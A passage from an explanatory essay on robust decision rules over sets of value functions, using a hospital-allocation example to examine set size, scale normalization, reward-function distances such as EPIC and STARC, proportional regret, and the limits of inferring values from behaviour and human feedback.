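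When the functions in the set represent people's values, a set that is too small leaves somebody out, even if every function in it is accurate. A set that is too large includes functions that nobody with a claim in the matter holds. This can easily happen if the authority includes every function within some distance of an average. Most of those functions may be nobody's, yet under maximin any of them could determine the policy. It therefore makes more sense to judge the set's size by who is missing and which functions nobody holds than by how far it extends from an average.

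If a set of permissible rankings is too small, the system treats an open question as settled and acts when it should ask. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. Suppose the person is rational but has two conflicting utility functions, and had to choose between incomparable options when teaching the robot. If the robot learns a single function from those choices and has no uncertainty about it, deferring is never its best action. If the robot can represent both functions and the person can report that options are incomparable, no other action dominates deferring. A set that is too large includes rankings that the people responsible have already rejected, so the system keeps asking about questions they consider closed.

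A set of permissible rankings also has a logical minimum size. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results in ethics in which plausible principles form a cycle. For example, three principles might require allocation X to be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Any single value function must violate at least one of them. Leaving only the last comparison open doesn't help, because the other two still imply that X is better than Z. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons must stay open. Two rankings are enough here: X, Y, Z and Z, X, Y, each listed from best to worst. They agree that X is better than Y and disagree about the other two pairs. If either ranking were removed, the remaining one would clearly violate a principle instead of leaving the conflict unresolved.

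### What coverage could mean

Coverage can keep its usual meaning when the guesses are about people's preferences. Suppose a company uses the same questionnaire and method to build a separate set for each of 1,000 users. With 95% coverage, about 950 of those sets would contain the user's true function. The figure describes the method and doesn't identify the users whose sets leave out their true function. But if the guesses are about one moral truth that applies to everybody, there is no series of similar cases in which to count successes, so the 95% can only express somebody's confidence.

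If the members are people's values, coverage could mean the share of people whose function is in the set. This is also a real frequency, which a survey could estimate. But a set with 95% coverage definitely omits the other 5% of people, and it matters who they are. One such set might miss residents scattered across the region, while another might miss everyone in a single district. The second could allow a policy that consistently fails that community.

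If membership means that a ranking is permissible, there is no true ranking for the set to cover. The closest substitute is Mousseau's check that the result is consistent with the person's views. An analyst could count how often people accept the recommendations, but the analyst's questions help form the convictions people use to judge those recommendations. A high acceptance rate might therefore reflect persuasive questioning.

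### Cutting the set because caution is expensive

Under minimax regret, removing r₂ changes the authority's choice from policy C to policy A. A scores 15 points more than C under r₁, 25 fewer under r₂ and 5 fewer under r₃.

Suppose first that the functions are guesses, and that the authority thinks r₁ has an 85% chance of being correct, r₂ 5% and r₃ 10%. Moving from C to A then gains 11 points on average (0.85 × 15 − 0.05 × 25 − 0.10 × 5). By moving, the authority accepts a small risk of a serious error in return for a probable improvement. It may still decide against the bet, but the average gain it would give up is plainly relevant, just as expense is relevant when an engineer stops short of designing for every conceivable load.

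Now suppose that 85% of residents hold r₁, 5% hold r₂ and 10% hold r₃. The calculation is identical and the average gain is again 11 points, but the residents who hold r₂ are now certain to lose 25 points by their own standard, while those who hold r₁ gain 15. If the authority makes the same move in twenty similar decisions, the holders of r₂ lose all twenty times. The average doesn't show this difference because a 5% chance of being wrong and a 5% share of the population have the same weight in the calculation.

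Someone might accept all this and still favour cutting r₂, because they think a large benefit to many people outweighs a loss to a few. That is a serious moral position, but it is one of the positions in dispute, since adding up benefits regardless of who receives them is close to what r₁ already does. Whether keeping r₂ is "expensive" also depends on which value function measures it: keeping r₂ loses 15 points under r₁ but gains 25 under r₂. The price of robustness can't settle the matter, because it is measured against a nominal member, and a set of people's values has none unless somebody appoints one. An authority that cites the years of life lost by keeping r₂ has let the holders of r₁ judge whether the holders of r₂ should count.

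The authority doesn't have to keep every function that someone holds. Under maximin, a single extreme member can determine the policy and leave everyone else much worse off. The authority can remove a function because nobody holds it, because its holder has no claim in this decision, or because it gives the residents of one district no value at all. Those reasons would apply even if keeping the function left nobody worse off, which provides a test. If the authority would keep r₂ in that case, its only reason for removing r₂ is the loss to others.

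In that case the authority can lower the guarantee and keep the member. Maximin selects B, which scores at least 60 points under all three functions. If the authority settles for a guarantee of 45, it can choose C, which halves the loss under r₁ from 30 points to 15. The holders of r₂ get less, but their loss is limited. Roy proposes a rule of this kind, which sets a result that the decision must guarantee in every scenario and a more ambitious target that it should reach in as many scenarios as possible. With a guarantee of 45 and a target of 70, Roy's rule would select C, because C reaches the target under r₁, while B never reaches it and A breaks the guarantee.

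Excluding r₂ removes the limit entirely. If a new policy D scores 92 under r₁, 0 under r₂ and 55 under r₃, minimax regret still selects C as long as r₂ is in the set. Without r₂, it selects D over A, giving up the last 20 points under r₂ to gain 2 under r₁ and 5 under r₃. An exclusion can do damage later even if it is harmless at first. Dropping r₃ from the original set doesn't change which policy either rule selects, but the holders of r₃ lose their protection against any policy proposed afterwards.

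The sacrifices a permissible ranking would require can be a proper reason to remove it, depending on who makes the decision. The authority may see what r₂'s ranking would require and conclude that the sickest patients should not have that much priority. It has then formed its values by considering a real trade-off, much as Mousseau describes. An engineer who deletes r₂ because the guaranteed score looks poor makes the same judgement without being entitled to. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who resolve them by committing to an option.

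Some decisions can't wait for a human answer. Spizzirri points out that a system that keeps several objectives open must still choose one policy, by an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a request for human judgement, and that such requests don't scale. Eckersley's list of possible responses also includes doing nothing and searching for a clearly better action, but Eckersley calls none of them ideal. An authority that can't ask people every time could approve a default policy in advance. It should record the default as its own decision, so that nobody later takes the shorter list of rankings as evidence that the missing ones were wrong.

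### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

Operations researchers could object that their uncertainty sets have always expressed caution as well as what might be true. Consider a planner who faces ten equally likely levels of demand and judges each decision by its average cost at the two worst levels. That average equals the highest weighted average cost possible when the weights on the ten levels add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/2. The permitted weights form an uncertainty set. Raising the cap to 1 gives the worst case, and lowering it to 1/10 gives the ordinary average. A larger set therefore makes the planner more cautious without changing what the planner knows about demand. Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown proved a general version of this correspondence for linear problems, linking convex uncertainty sets to a large family of risk measures.

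Sets of utility functions can work in the same way. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes a model by Cerreia-Vioglio and co-workers in which the decision maker values a gamble at the lowest sure amount that any function in the set treats as equivalent to it. If the gamble is an even chance of £100 or nothing, a function that scores money at face value makes it worth £50, and one that scores money by its square root makes it worth £25. Someone with both functions in their set values the gamble at £25, and a more risk-averse third function would lower that figure. Adding functions makes this person more cautious, and none of the functions has to be the true one.

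Roy supports the objection even for physical quantities. In one of his examples, engineers planned a water network around each neighbourhood's most probable demand over thirty years. Planning for a range of demands would have been better, but somebody has to choose the range. Roy observes that removing one unlikely extreme scenario can lead to a very different "robust" network. He adds that worst-case rules suit only people who are very averse to risk, and that the desired protection is "eminently subjective".

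The objection is correct that no set size follows from facts alone, but it doesn't follow that all reductions in caution are alike. When the planner lowers the cap on the weights, every level of demand stays in the calculation. The authority could do the same with its three value functions by capping the weight on each one's regret. It selects C with a cap of 1, is indifferent between B and C at 1/2, and selects B at 1/3. No cap makes it select A, which it would select if it removed r₂. An authority can therefore become less cautious without excluding anybody, so a general argument against excessive caution doesn't justify an exclusion.

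It also matters who bears the risk. An investor who chooses a smaller set risks their own money. If the water engineers drop the scenario in which demand soars in one neighbourhood, the people who live there bear most of the consequences, so cutting a set of guesses can also be unfair to particular people. But nobody is harmed if the engineers turn out to be right about demand, whereas being right about the facts would not help the residents whose values the authority had removed.

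Analysts in operations research have also worked for decades with contested parameters, without agreeing that a correct value exists. Eckersley mentions the "value of a statistical life", which the US Environmental Protection Agency bases on what people will pay to avoid similar risks, and the quality-adjusted life year used by Britain's National Health Service. Discount rates, which convert future benefits into present ones, are another example. A health benefit worth £1 million in fifty years is worth about £608,000 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only £228,000 at 3%.

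This shows that the boundary runs between kinds of parameter, not between operations research and AI, and that it can run through a single parameter. Disagreement about discount rates, for example, is partly about how fast incomes will grow and partly about how much the welfare of future people should count. Roy (2010), in *Two conceptions of decision aiding*, describes a mainly positivist and a mainly constructivist conception of the analyst's work and says that they are not incompatible. An authority choosing a range of discount rates could use both. It could build a set of growth forecasts from past data and drop the extremes when guarding against them costs too much. The possible weights on future people's welfare need a separate list, with a reason for each entry and a named body responsible for any removal.

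## Put the value functions on one scale

A planner who is unsure of the costs on 200 delivery routes can list them in pounds or pence. Switching from pounds to pence multiplies every cost by 100, so the best decision stays the same. Each value function, however, has its own scale, and anyone can change one scale without changing the others.

In standard decision theory, a utility function records a person's preferences between gambles. Those preferences determine the function only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* notes that u and 100u represent the same preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical article, points out that utility functions alone therefore can't show whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is stronger than Bob's preference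 for beer over vodka. The hospital example has so far avoided this problem by assuming that a point means the same on all three scales.

### The same preferences, a different choice

Suppose the adviser who supplied r₁ had used a different scale, on which every score is 0.4 times as large.

| Policy | 0.4 × r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
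| B | 24 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

The adviser's preferences are the same as before: A is best, B is worst and C is exactly halfway between them. But maximin now selects C instead of B, and minimax regret selects B instead of C. (Randomizing between policies would now do slightly better under both rules, so we assume that the authority must pick one outright.)

Lowering the scores on r₁ gives it more influence under maximin, because it becomes the worst case for both B and C, but less under minimax regret, because its regrets shrink. An adviser who wanted more influence would therefore shrink their scores under maximin and stretch them under minimax regret, which is a reason to check for exaggerated scores.

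Adding a constant to every score on one value function can change the choice under maximin but not under minimax regret. If the authority subtracts 40 from every r₁ score, the worst scores of A, B and C become 20, 20 and 35, and maximin selects C. Regret is a difference between two scores on the same function, so the constant cancels. Maximin therefore requires a common zero and a common unit, while minimax regret requires only a common unit.

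The choice of scale can also stop some value functions in the set from affecting the decision. If the authority adds 100 to every score under r₂ and r₃, r₁ gives the lowest score for all three policies, so r₁ alone determines the maximin choice, which is A.

### What each normalization assumes

A normalization chooses one version of each function so that all of them share a scale. Range normalization gives each function's worst policy a score of 0 and its best policy a score of 1. Across the three hospital policies, C then scores 0.5 under r₁, 0.625 under r₂ and 0.5 under r₃, while A and B each score 0 under at least one function. Both decision rules select C. They always agree on this scale because each function's best policy scores 1, so a policy's regret is 1 minus its score.

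Range normalization gives r₃ as much weight as r₁, even though r₃ separates the policies by only 10 points on the original scale. On that scale, removing r₂ moved the minimax regret choice from C to A. After normalization, the choice stays at C because A's regret under r₃ is large enough on its own to keep A from being chosen. Whether excluding a value function changes the chosen policy can therefore depend on the scale.

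Range normalization assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is equally important under every value function in the set. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a case where this seems wrong. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so if she weighs the theories by her confidence, she should not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%. Worst-case rules don't use confidence at all, so a function with only two levels, like the ban on lying, could determine their result just as easily.

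The article favors variance normalization, which gives every function the same spread of scores around its average. It bases this on a principle of "equal say", that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence on the person's decisions. The argument assumes that decisions are made by weighting each theory's scores by confidence and adding them up. Maximin and minimax regret don't add scores across theories, so using variance normalization with them needs a separate defence.

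Variance also depends on how the options are listed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, shows that adding a copy of an existing policy changes the variance but not the range. If the authority's staff prepared ten versions of policy A that differed only in their letterheads, they could change the weight of r₁ relative to r₂. The post concludes that range normalization has the best formal properties, although its author finds it more meaningful to normalize by the gap between a random policy and the best one.

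Both methods also require choosing which options to include. Normalizing separately for each decision is easy, but it can produce cycles, in which the authority picks A over B, B over C and C over A. It also prevents any function from treating one decision as more important than another. Normalizing across every decision the authority might face avoids both problems, and it restores the original table if each of the three functions runs from 0 to 100 over that whole range. But it is harder, because somebody has to estimate where today's policies fall among all conceivable ones.

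A shared baseline sets the zero instead. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes that every function score 0 for what would happen if the system shut down. A maximin system then acts only if it expects no score to fall below 0. Suppose last year's hospital allocation, which the authority can't repeat, scored 55, 40 and 52 under the three functions. Relative to it, A gains 35 under r₁ but loses 20 under r₂ and 2 under r₃. B gains 5, 20 and 8, and C gains 20, 5 and 3. Maximin selects B, but it would select C if r₁ were on the smaller scale, because the functions share a zero but not a unit. The signs don't depend on the units, so A is worse than last year's allocation under r₂ and r₃ on any scale. The baseline isn't neutral either, because someone who thinks last year's care of the sickest was a scandal won't accept it as the zero.

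| Scale | What it makes equal | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points as given | Nothing; it assumes that points already match | B | C |
| r₁ multiplied by 0.4 | Nothing | C | B |
| Range over the three policies | Gap between worst and best available | C | C |
| Range over all decisions, 0 to 100 for each function | Gap between worst and best conceivable | B | C |
| Variance over the three policies, with each average set to 0 | Spread around the average | C | C |
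| Last year's allocation as zero, points as given | The zero only | B | C |

The right choice of scale depends partly on why the functions are in the set. If they are guesses at one moral truth, there may be a correct way to compare them, but a method that looks natural can determine in advance which one prevails. Total utilitarianism values the sum of people's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. If we match the two theories on worlds with a single inhabitant, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people, whereas the average view prevails if we match them on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

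When the functions represent people's values, normalizing them can be a rule of fairness that stops one person with very strong preferences from controlling the result, even if the preferences really are that strong. When the functions represent permissible rankings, there may be no correct scale, so the authority should try several defensible ones. In the hospital case, this test would rule out A on every scale in the table but leave the choice between B and C open.

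### What a radius measures

Scale also affects sets defined as a ball around an estimate. The obvious way to measure distance between two functions is the Euclidean distance between their values across all outcomes. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that this distance can be large between functions that rank all policies identically and tiny between functions that rank them in opposite orders.

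The hospital scores show both problems. Doubling r₁ changes no preferences but moves it a distance of about 132. Multiplying r₁ by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two functions that have opposite preferences but are only 2.6 apart. A ball of radius 10 around r₁ therefore excludes 2r₁, which has the same preferences, while a ball of the same radius around 0.01r₁ includes −0.01r₁, which has the opposite preferences. A radius of 10 is meaningful only after we choose the scale and how to measure distance.

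Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores irrelevant differences. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if

r′(s, a, s′) = λ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive number λ and some function Φ. Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, and γ the weight of each step relative to the one before. The Φ terms, known as potential shaping, add a bonus for entering a situation and take it back on leaving. Over a long run, their total depends only on the starting point and can't change which policy is best.

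EPIC first converts each function to a standard form without shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of situations and actions, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions and 1 for exact opposites, and rescaling either function doesn't change it. Applying the formula directly to the hospital scores, with equal weight on A, B and C, puts r₂ and r₃ only 0.07 apart, while r₁ is almost 1 from r₂ and exactly 1 from r₃. So over these policies, the set effectively contains two opposing value functions.

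That result depends on the policies included. Adding the earlier policy D, which scores 92 under r₁, 0 under r₂ and 55 under r₃, increases the distance between r₂ and r₃ from 0.07 to 0.44, because D scores very low under r₂ but not under r₃. EPIC also depends on its chosen distribution. Broad coverage helps expose such disagreements, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that it can mean evaluating a learned reward function on inputs outside its training data, where its outputs are inaccurate.

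A useful radius should also limit the damage from being wrong. Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising one function when another is correct loses at most

16K‖r‖₂/(1 − γ) × distance

where ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the correct function's rewards, and K allows for transitions that the best policies make more often than the chosen distribution does. The bound can be very loose. With ten situations, two actions and equal weight on every transition, K may be as high as 200. If γ is 0.9, a distance of 0.01 then limits the loss only to 320 times ‖r‖₂.

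STARC distances give a more useful guarantee. They remove shaping and other differences that can't affect the ranking of policies in a given environment, divide each function by a measure of its size, and compare the results. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a policy chosen for one function loses at most U × distance under the other, where U is a constant for a given environment and version of the distance. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under that other function. They prove a matching lower bound too, so a large distance means the functions really conflict. In tests on 49,152 pairs of functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

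The radius of a STARC ball can therefore express a tolerance. If every member lies within ε of the estimate, the best policy for the estimate loses at most a share Uε under any of them. But the ball contains every rescaled and shifted version of each member, so the worst raw score over it is minus infinity. Maximin still needs one normalized version of each function, because the distance determines which functions are in the set but not how much each one counts.

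Sets of utility functions for money allow a simpler solution. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* fixes every function at 0 for the lowest amount and 1 for the highest before drawing a ball around the estimate. For rising functions fixed in this way, the Kantorovich distance it uses equals the area between their curves. On a scale from £0 to £100, a function that scores money at face value and one that uses its square root are about 16.7 apart, so a ball of radius 10 around the first excludes the second. If the scale runs to £1,000, the distance becomes 167, so the radius means little without the two end points.

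Fixing two points works because everybody in this setting prefers £100 to nothing. The hospital's members don't all rank A and B the same way, so those policies can't serve as the end points. The authority would need two outcomes that every member ranks the same way, such as no hospital care and care with an unlimited budget.

### A price for each member

Operations researchers measure the price of robustness at one nominal value, but with several value functions there is a separate price for each. Choosing B over A loses 30 points under r₁, gains 40 under r₂ and gains 10 under r₃.

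Adding these figures is meaningful only if a point is worth the same under each value function. The sum is then a net gain of 20. If a point of r₁ is worth twice as much as a point of the others, the result is a net loss of 10. The total changes sign when a point of r₁ is worth 5/3 of a point of the others, and the preferences don't determine what the points are worth relative to each other.

The authority can still report the loss under each value function in the set. Each share below is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst of the three policies.

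| Change from A | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B, in points | −30 | +40 | +10 |
| To B, as a share of the gap | −100% | +100% | +100% |
| To C, in points | −15 | +25 | +5 |
| To C, as a share of the gap | −50% | +62.5% | +50% |

Changing a function's scale changes its points but not the signs or the shares. The signs are enough to reject some policies without normalization. For example, a policy scoring 70, 40 and 50 would be worse than C under every function in the set, on any scale. The shares depend on which policies set the gap. C loses the same share under r₁ and r₃, but this doesn't establish that the two losses are equally serious.

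The cost–protection curve from operations research becomes one curve for each value function in the set, plotted against the size of the set. A decision maker can use these curves to see which value functions score lower with more protection and which score higher. Choosing a point still requires weighing some value functions against others, and rules based on targets or shares need separate checks for whether they depend on scale.

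### When two members are exact opposites

Shares also make it possible to prove a limit on what any policy can achieve. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines proportional regret as

(best score − policy's score) / (best score − worst score)

with all scores taken under the same function. It runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and neither a positive multiple nor an added constant affects it. Ordinary regret lacks this property, since a regret of 1 under r becomes 10 under 10r.

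Suppose the set contains both r and −mr + b, where m is positive. The second function ranks policies in the opposite order from the first. Turner proves that under any policy, at least one function in the set loses at least half of its attainable value, unless r assigns every policy the same value.

To prove this, suppose a policy loses a share p under r. Under the reversed function, the best and worst policies change places, so the same policy loses 1 − p. Since p and 1 − p add up to one, the larger of them is at least one half. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized policy also has some p.

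The hospital set already contains such a pair, r₁ and r₃. For policies A, B and C, r₃ equals 80 − r₁/3. C loses 15 of the 30 points at stake under r₁ and 5 of the 10 at stake under r₃, which is half of each. No policy or mixture drawn from these three can do better than C under both r₁ and r₃.

When a set is drawn from opposed parties, therefore, the worst proportional loss cannot fall below one half while both parties remain in it, whatever the set's size. Giving each side its way half the time would meet that limit exactly. Doing better requires either a policy outside the current conflict or the removal of one side, and removing a side needs its own justification. The authority could also lower the reported loss by measuring it differently, but the outcome would stay the same. Suppose it adds a policy that closes every hospital and scores 0 under all three functions. C's losses fall to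 17% under r₁ and 8% under r₃, although nobody would choose the new policy and the dispute over A, B and C is unchanged. The shares are therefore more informative if the worst policy in the calculation is one the authority might seriously adopt.

A set can also include opposites by accident. Turner shows that the limit applies whenever the set includes every way of giving each situation a score between two fixed numbers, however close together they are. If the authority says only that A, B and C each score between 49 and 51, the set includes both 51, 49, 50 and 49, 51, 50, which are opposites. Narrowing the interval doesn't remove the conflict, because preferences don't depend on the size of the gaps. An EPIC ball with a radius below 0.5 can't contain exact opposites, because any two members are less than 1 apart, but its members may still conflict badly.

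The limit assumes that the system never learns which function is correct. Turner also considers a supervisor who can switch the system to the best policy for the correct function after t steps. If the system can always return to its starting point within k steps, the worst proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this bound is 14%. It doesn't cover irreversible early decisions, which can still lose everything. It also assumes that correction is perfect and that there is a correct function for the supervisor to reveal. Two parties who keep disagreeing may never provide one, and switching to the policy that one of them prefers would give that party its way.

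## Find out how far evidence can narrow the set

Turner's supervisor already knows which value function is correct and switches the system to the best policy after a few steps. A health authority has no such supervisor and must rely on evidence. For an ordinary parameter such as average weekly sales, a retailer who records a hundred times as many weeks can narrow the range of plausible values about tenfold, and will find out from later sales if the range is too narrow. With value functions, the set may stop narrowing while very different candidates remain, and later evidence may never reveal that the set is too narrow.

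### Behaviour that fits many value functions

Suppose the authority tries to learn an experienced manager's values by watching the manager's decisions. The manager picks A whenever it is available, and picks C over B. Several explanations fit these choices. The obvious one is that the manager holds r₁, which ranks the policies A, C, B. The manager could also hold r₃, which ranks them in the opposite order, and always do the reverse of what it recommends. Or the manager could be following an old rule of funding the largest hospitals first, if that rule happens to favour A and then C. Watching ten more years of the same decisions wouldn't show which explanation is right.

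*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. The paper splits behaviour into two parts that nobody can observe, a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a way of acting and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner with p(R) = π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. So even an observer who knew how the person would act in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

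Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and in another, they want exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. The sensible explanation is longer than the first two because it must specify which biases people have and how strong each one is. This part of the argument is less secure than the first result, which doesn't depend on it, because it relies on choosing a "reasonable" programming language and supports the last step with examples rather than a proof.

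People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. The authority can reasonably assume that managers don't always do the opposite of what they value. But its set then depends on that assumption as well as on the data, and more data of the same kind won't test the assumption.

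### What unlimited data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume a more favourable case, in which the analyst has unlimited data and knows exactly how people's values produce it. They then work out which reward functions would produce identical data.

The answer depends on the kind of data. Someone who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but little about how much better they are. Mistakes can reveal more. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers widely use to train reward models on comparisons:

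chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If a person chooses A 73% of the time, their scores for the two options are then one unit apart, and at 95% the scores are about three units apart. Comparisons with errors of this kind therefore show how strong a preference is, whereas error-free comparisons show only its direction. But the analyst has to trust the model of errors, because a person who chooses A 73% of the time could have a weak preference and judge carefully, or have a strong one and judge carelessly.

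Choices between actions with uncertain results also fail to distinguish some value functions. Suppose an operation leads to full recovery half the time and to lasting disability otherwise. The three value functions below all give it an average score of 50, so they fit the same decisions about when to operate.

| Score for recovery | Score for disability | Average at 50% recovery | Average at 90% recovery |
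|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 74 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 26 |

Now a new technique raises the recovery rate to 90%, and the alternative is a drug that scores 60. The operation is better under the first function and the drug is better under the other two, but all three fit past decisions equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any value at all. Nobody would believe the third function, which scores disability above recovery, but the record of operations doesn't rule it out. Asking people to compare the outcomes directly would help. Under the assumed error model, unlimited comparisons of short sequences of events determine the reward for everything that can happen.

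The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if conditions stay the same. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study determine the best policy in a fixed environment, even when they leave the reward function open. For example, a route planner can recommend good routes even if the data don't show why drivers avoid a hill. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

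Later work offers ways to reduce the ambiguity, but each adds an assumption or needs a different kind of data. For example, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which covers settings with several decision makers, uses observations of people in varied environments to try to recover only the features of their rewards that matter strategically. Many analysts adopt a convention that makes the estimate unique without adding any evidence for it, such as fixing the reward of one action in every situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this as picking one representative from all the reward functions that fit.

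Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of candidates. They assume an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best, and keep only the reward functions that respect every limit. Adding people can then shrink the set but never enlarge it. Suppose three officials share the same values but choose A, B and C, and the authority assumes that no choice falls more than 20 points short. Choosing A falls 40 points short under r₂, and choosing B falls 30 short under r₁, so only r₃ remains. With a limit of 40 points, all three functions remain, and a thousand more officials choosing among the same policies wouldn't remove any of them. A limit below 10 would leave no function, which would show that the limit was too low. The choices don't show whether 20 or 40 is right. Kim and colleagues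 also acknowledge that a function that scores everything equally would pass every such test.

### A floor under the size

A rule that shrinks a set as answers accumulate should therefore stop at a floor:

radius = floor + c/√n

Here n is the number of answers, c reflects their random error, and the floor is the disagreement that would remain with unlimited answers. If the floor is 20 points and c is 300, the radius is 50 after 100 answers, 23 after 10,000 and 20.3 after a million. Without the floor, the radius after a million answers would be 0.3, and the set would exclude functions that fit the answers as well as those it kept.

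The authority can estimate the floor before it collects any data. It lists the plausible ways values could lead to the answers, finds the value functions that would produce identical answers under each, and measures how much their rankings of the options differ. In the operation example, the floor is zero at a 50% recovery rate because all three functions rank the drug first. At 90%, the drug still has the smallest maximum regret, at 14 points. If the authority rules out the function that favours disability by assumption, without new data, the choice switches to the operation and the floor drops to 10.

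This calculation includes only the accounts of behaviour that someone listed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard accounts are wrong in most applications, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. But if a floor makes the authority keep protecting against a function that the evidence has ruled out, the authority will make the same unnecessary sacrifice in every decision. The floor should therefore cover the functions that the evidence can't separate, not every function that was once in the set.

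### No outcome discloses the true function

A year after adopting policy A, the authority will know how many years of life the policy gained and how the sickest patients fared. Each value function takes those results as inputs. If everything turned out as predicted, A would still score 90 under r₁ and 20 under r₂, and the results would not show which score was correct. The third of the seven assumptions, that outcomes later reveal the value, therefore fails here, so the authority cannot use the usual check on whether a set was too small.

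The authority could ask residents a year later whether they endorse the policy. Their answers are informative if the members of the set are people's values. But patients who died under policy A can't answer, and residents who do answer haven't lived under policy B. The answers may also depend on the questionnaire. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and an experiment in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. If the members are guesses at a moral truth, endorsement adds only another opinion about it.

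Complaints arrive without a questionnaire, but they come mainly from people who are able to complain. Suppose the authority treats 10,000 patients and 2% complain even when their care is good, which gives 200 complaints. If policy A fails all 500 of the sickest patients, who are so ill that only 5% of them complain, the total rises to 215, which looks like ordinary variation. An absence of complaints therefore doesn't show that a set of people's values is complete. A complaint does show that the set is incomplete if it expresses a considered view that no member of the set represents.

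Experts could judge the results instead. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, explain why this is difficult when AI systems respond to people in distress. The consequences develop over months or years, the evaluator sees only an isolated text, and the same reply can help one person and harm another. Even a clear outcome, such as a later crisis, would mainly test the expert's prediction and wouldn't settle how much risk is worth taking to keep a person talking. Developers of language models often use a second reward model as the standard of truth, but its scores are not observed outcomes.

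### Noise, misreadings and lasting disagreement

When people who label AI outputs disagree, analysts often average the labels. Averaging removes random error, but it also hides people who would give the same minority answer every time. Suppose 60% of labels favour one response over another. Every labeller might pick that response 60% of the time, or 60% of labellers might always pick it while the rest never do. In both cases, two different people agree 52% of the time. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the cases, because the two answers match 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

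The analyst also needs to know who gave each label. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that standard training on anonymous labels can reach at most one setting of the parameters the data can identify, whatever mix of questions the developer chooses. If labels are weighted by person, training can reach any weighted compromise between the people. Removing names from a dataset therefore takes away the choice between compromises before anyone has discussed it.

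Recent studies have found both noise and stable differences in people's judgments of AI responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If a person has a fixed preference and each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, two answers match 68% of the time. Two people with identical values and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time, so that level of agreement isn't evidence that their values differ. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives a rough idea of how much disagreement noise could explain.

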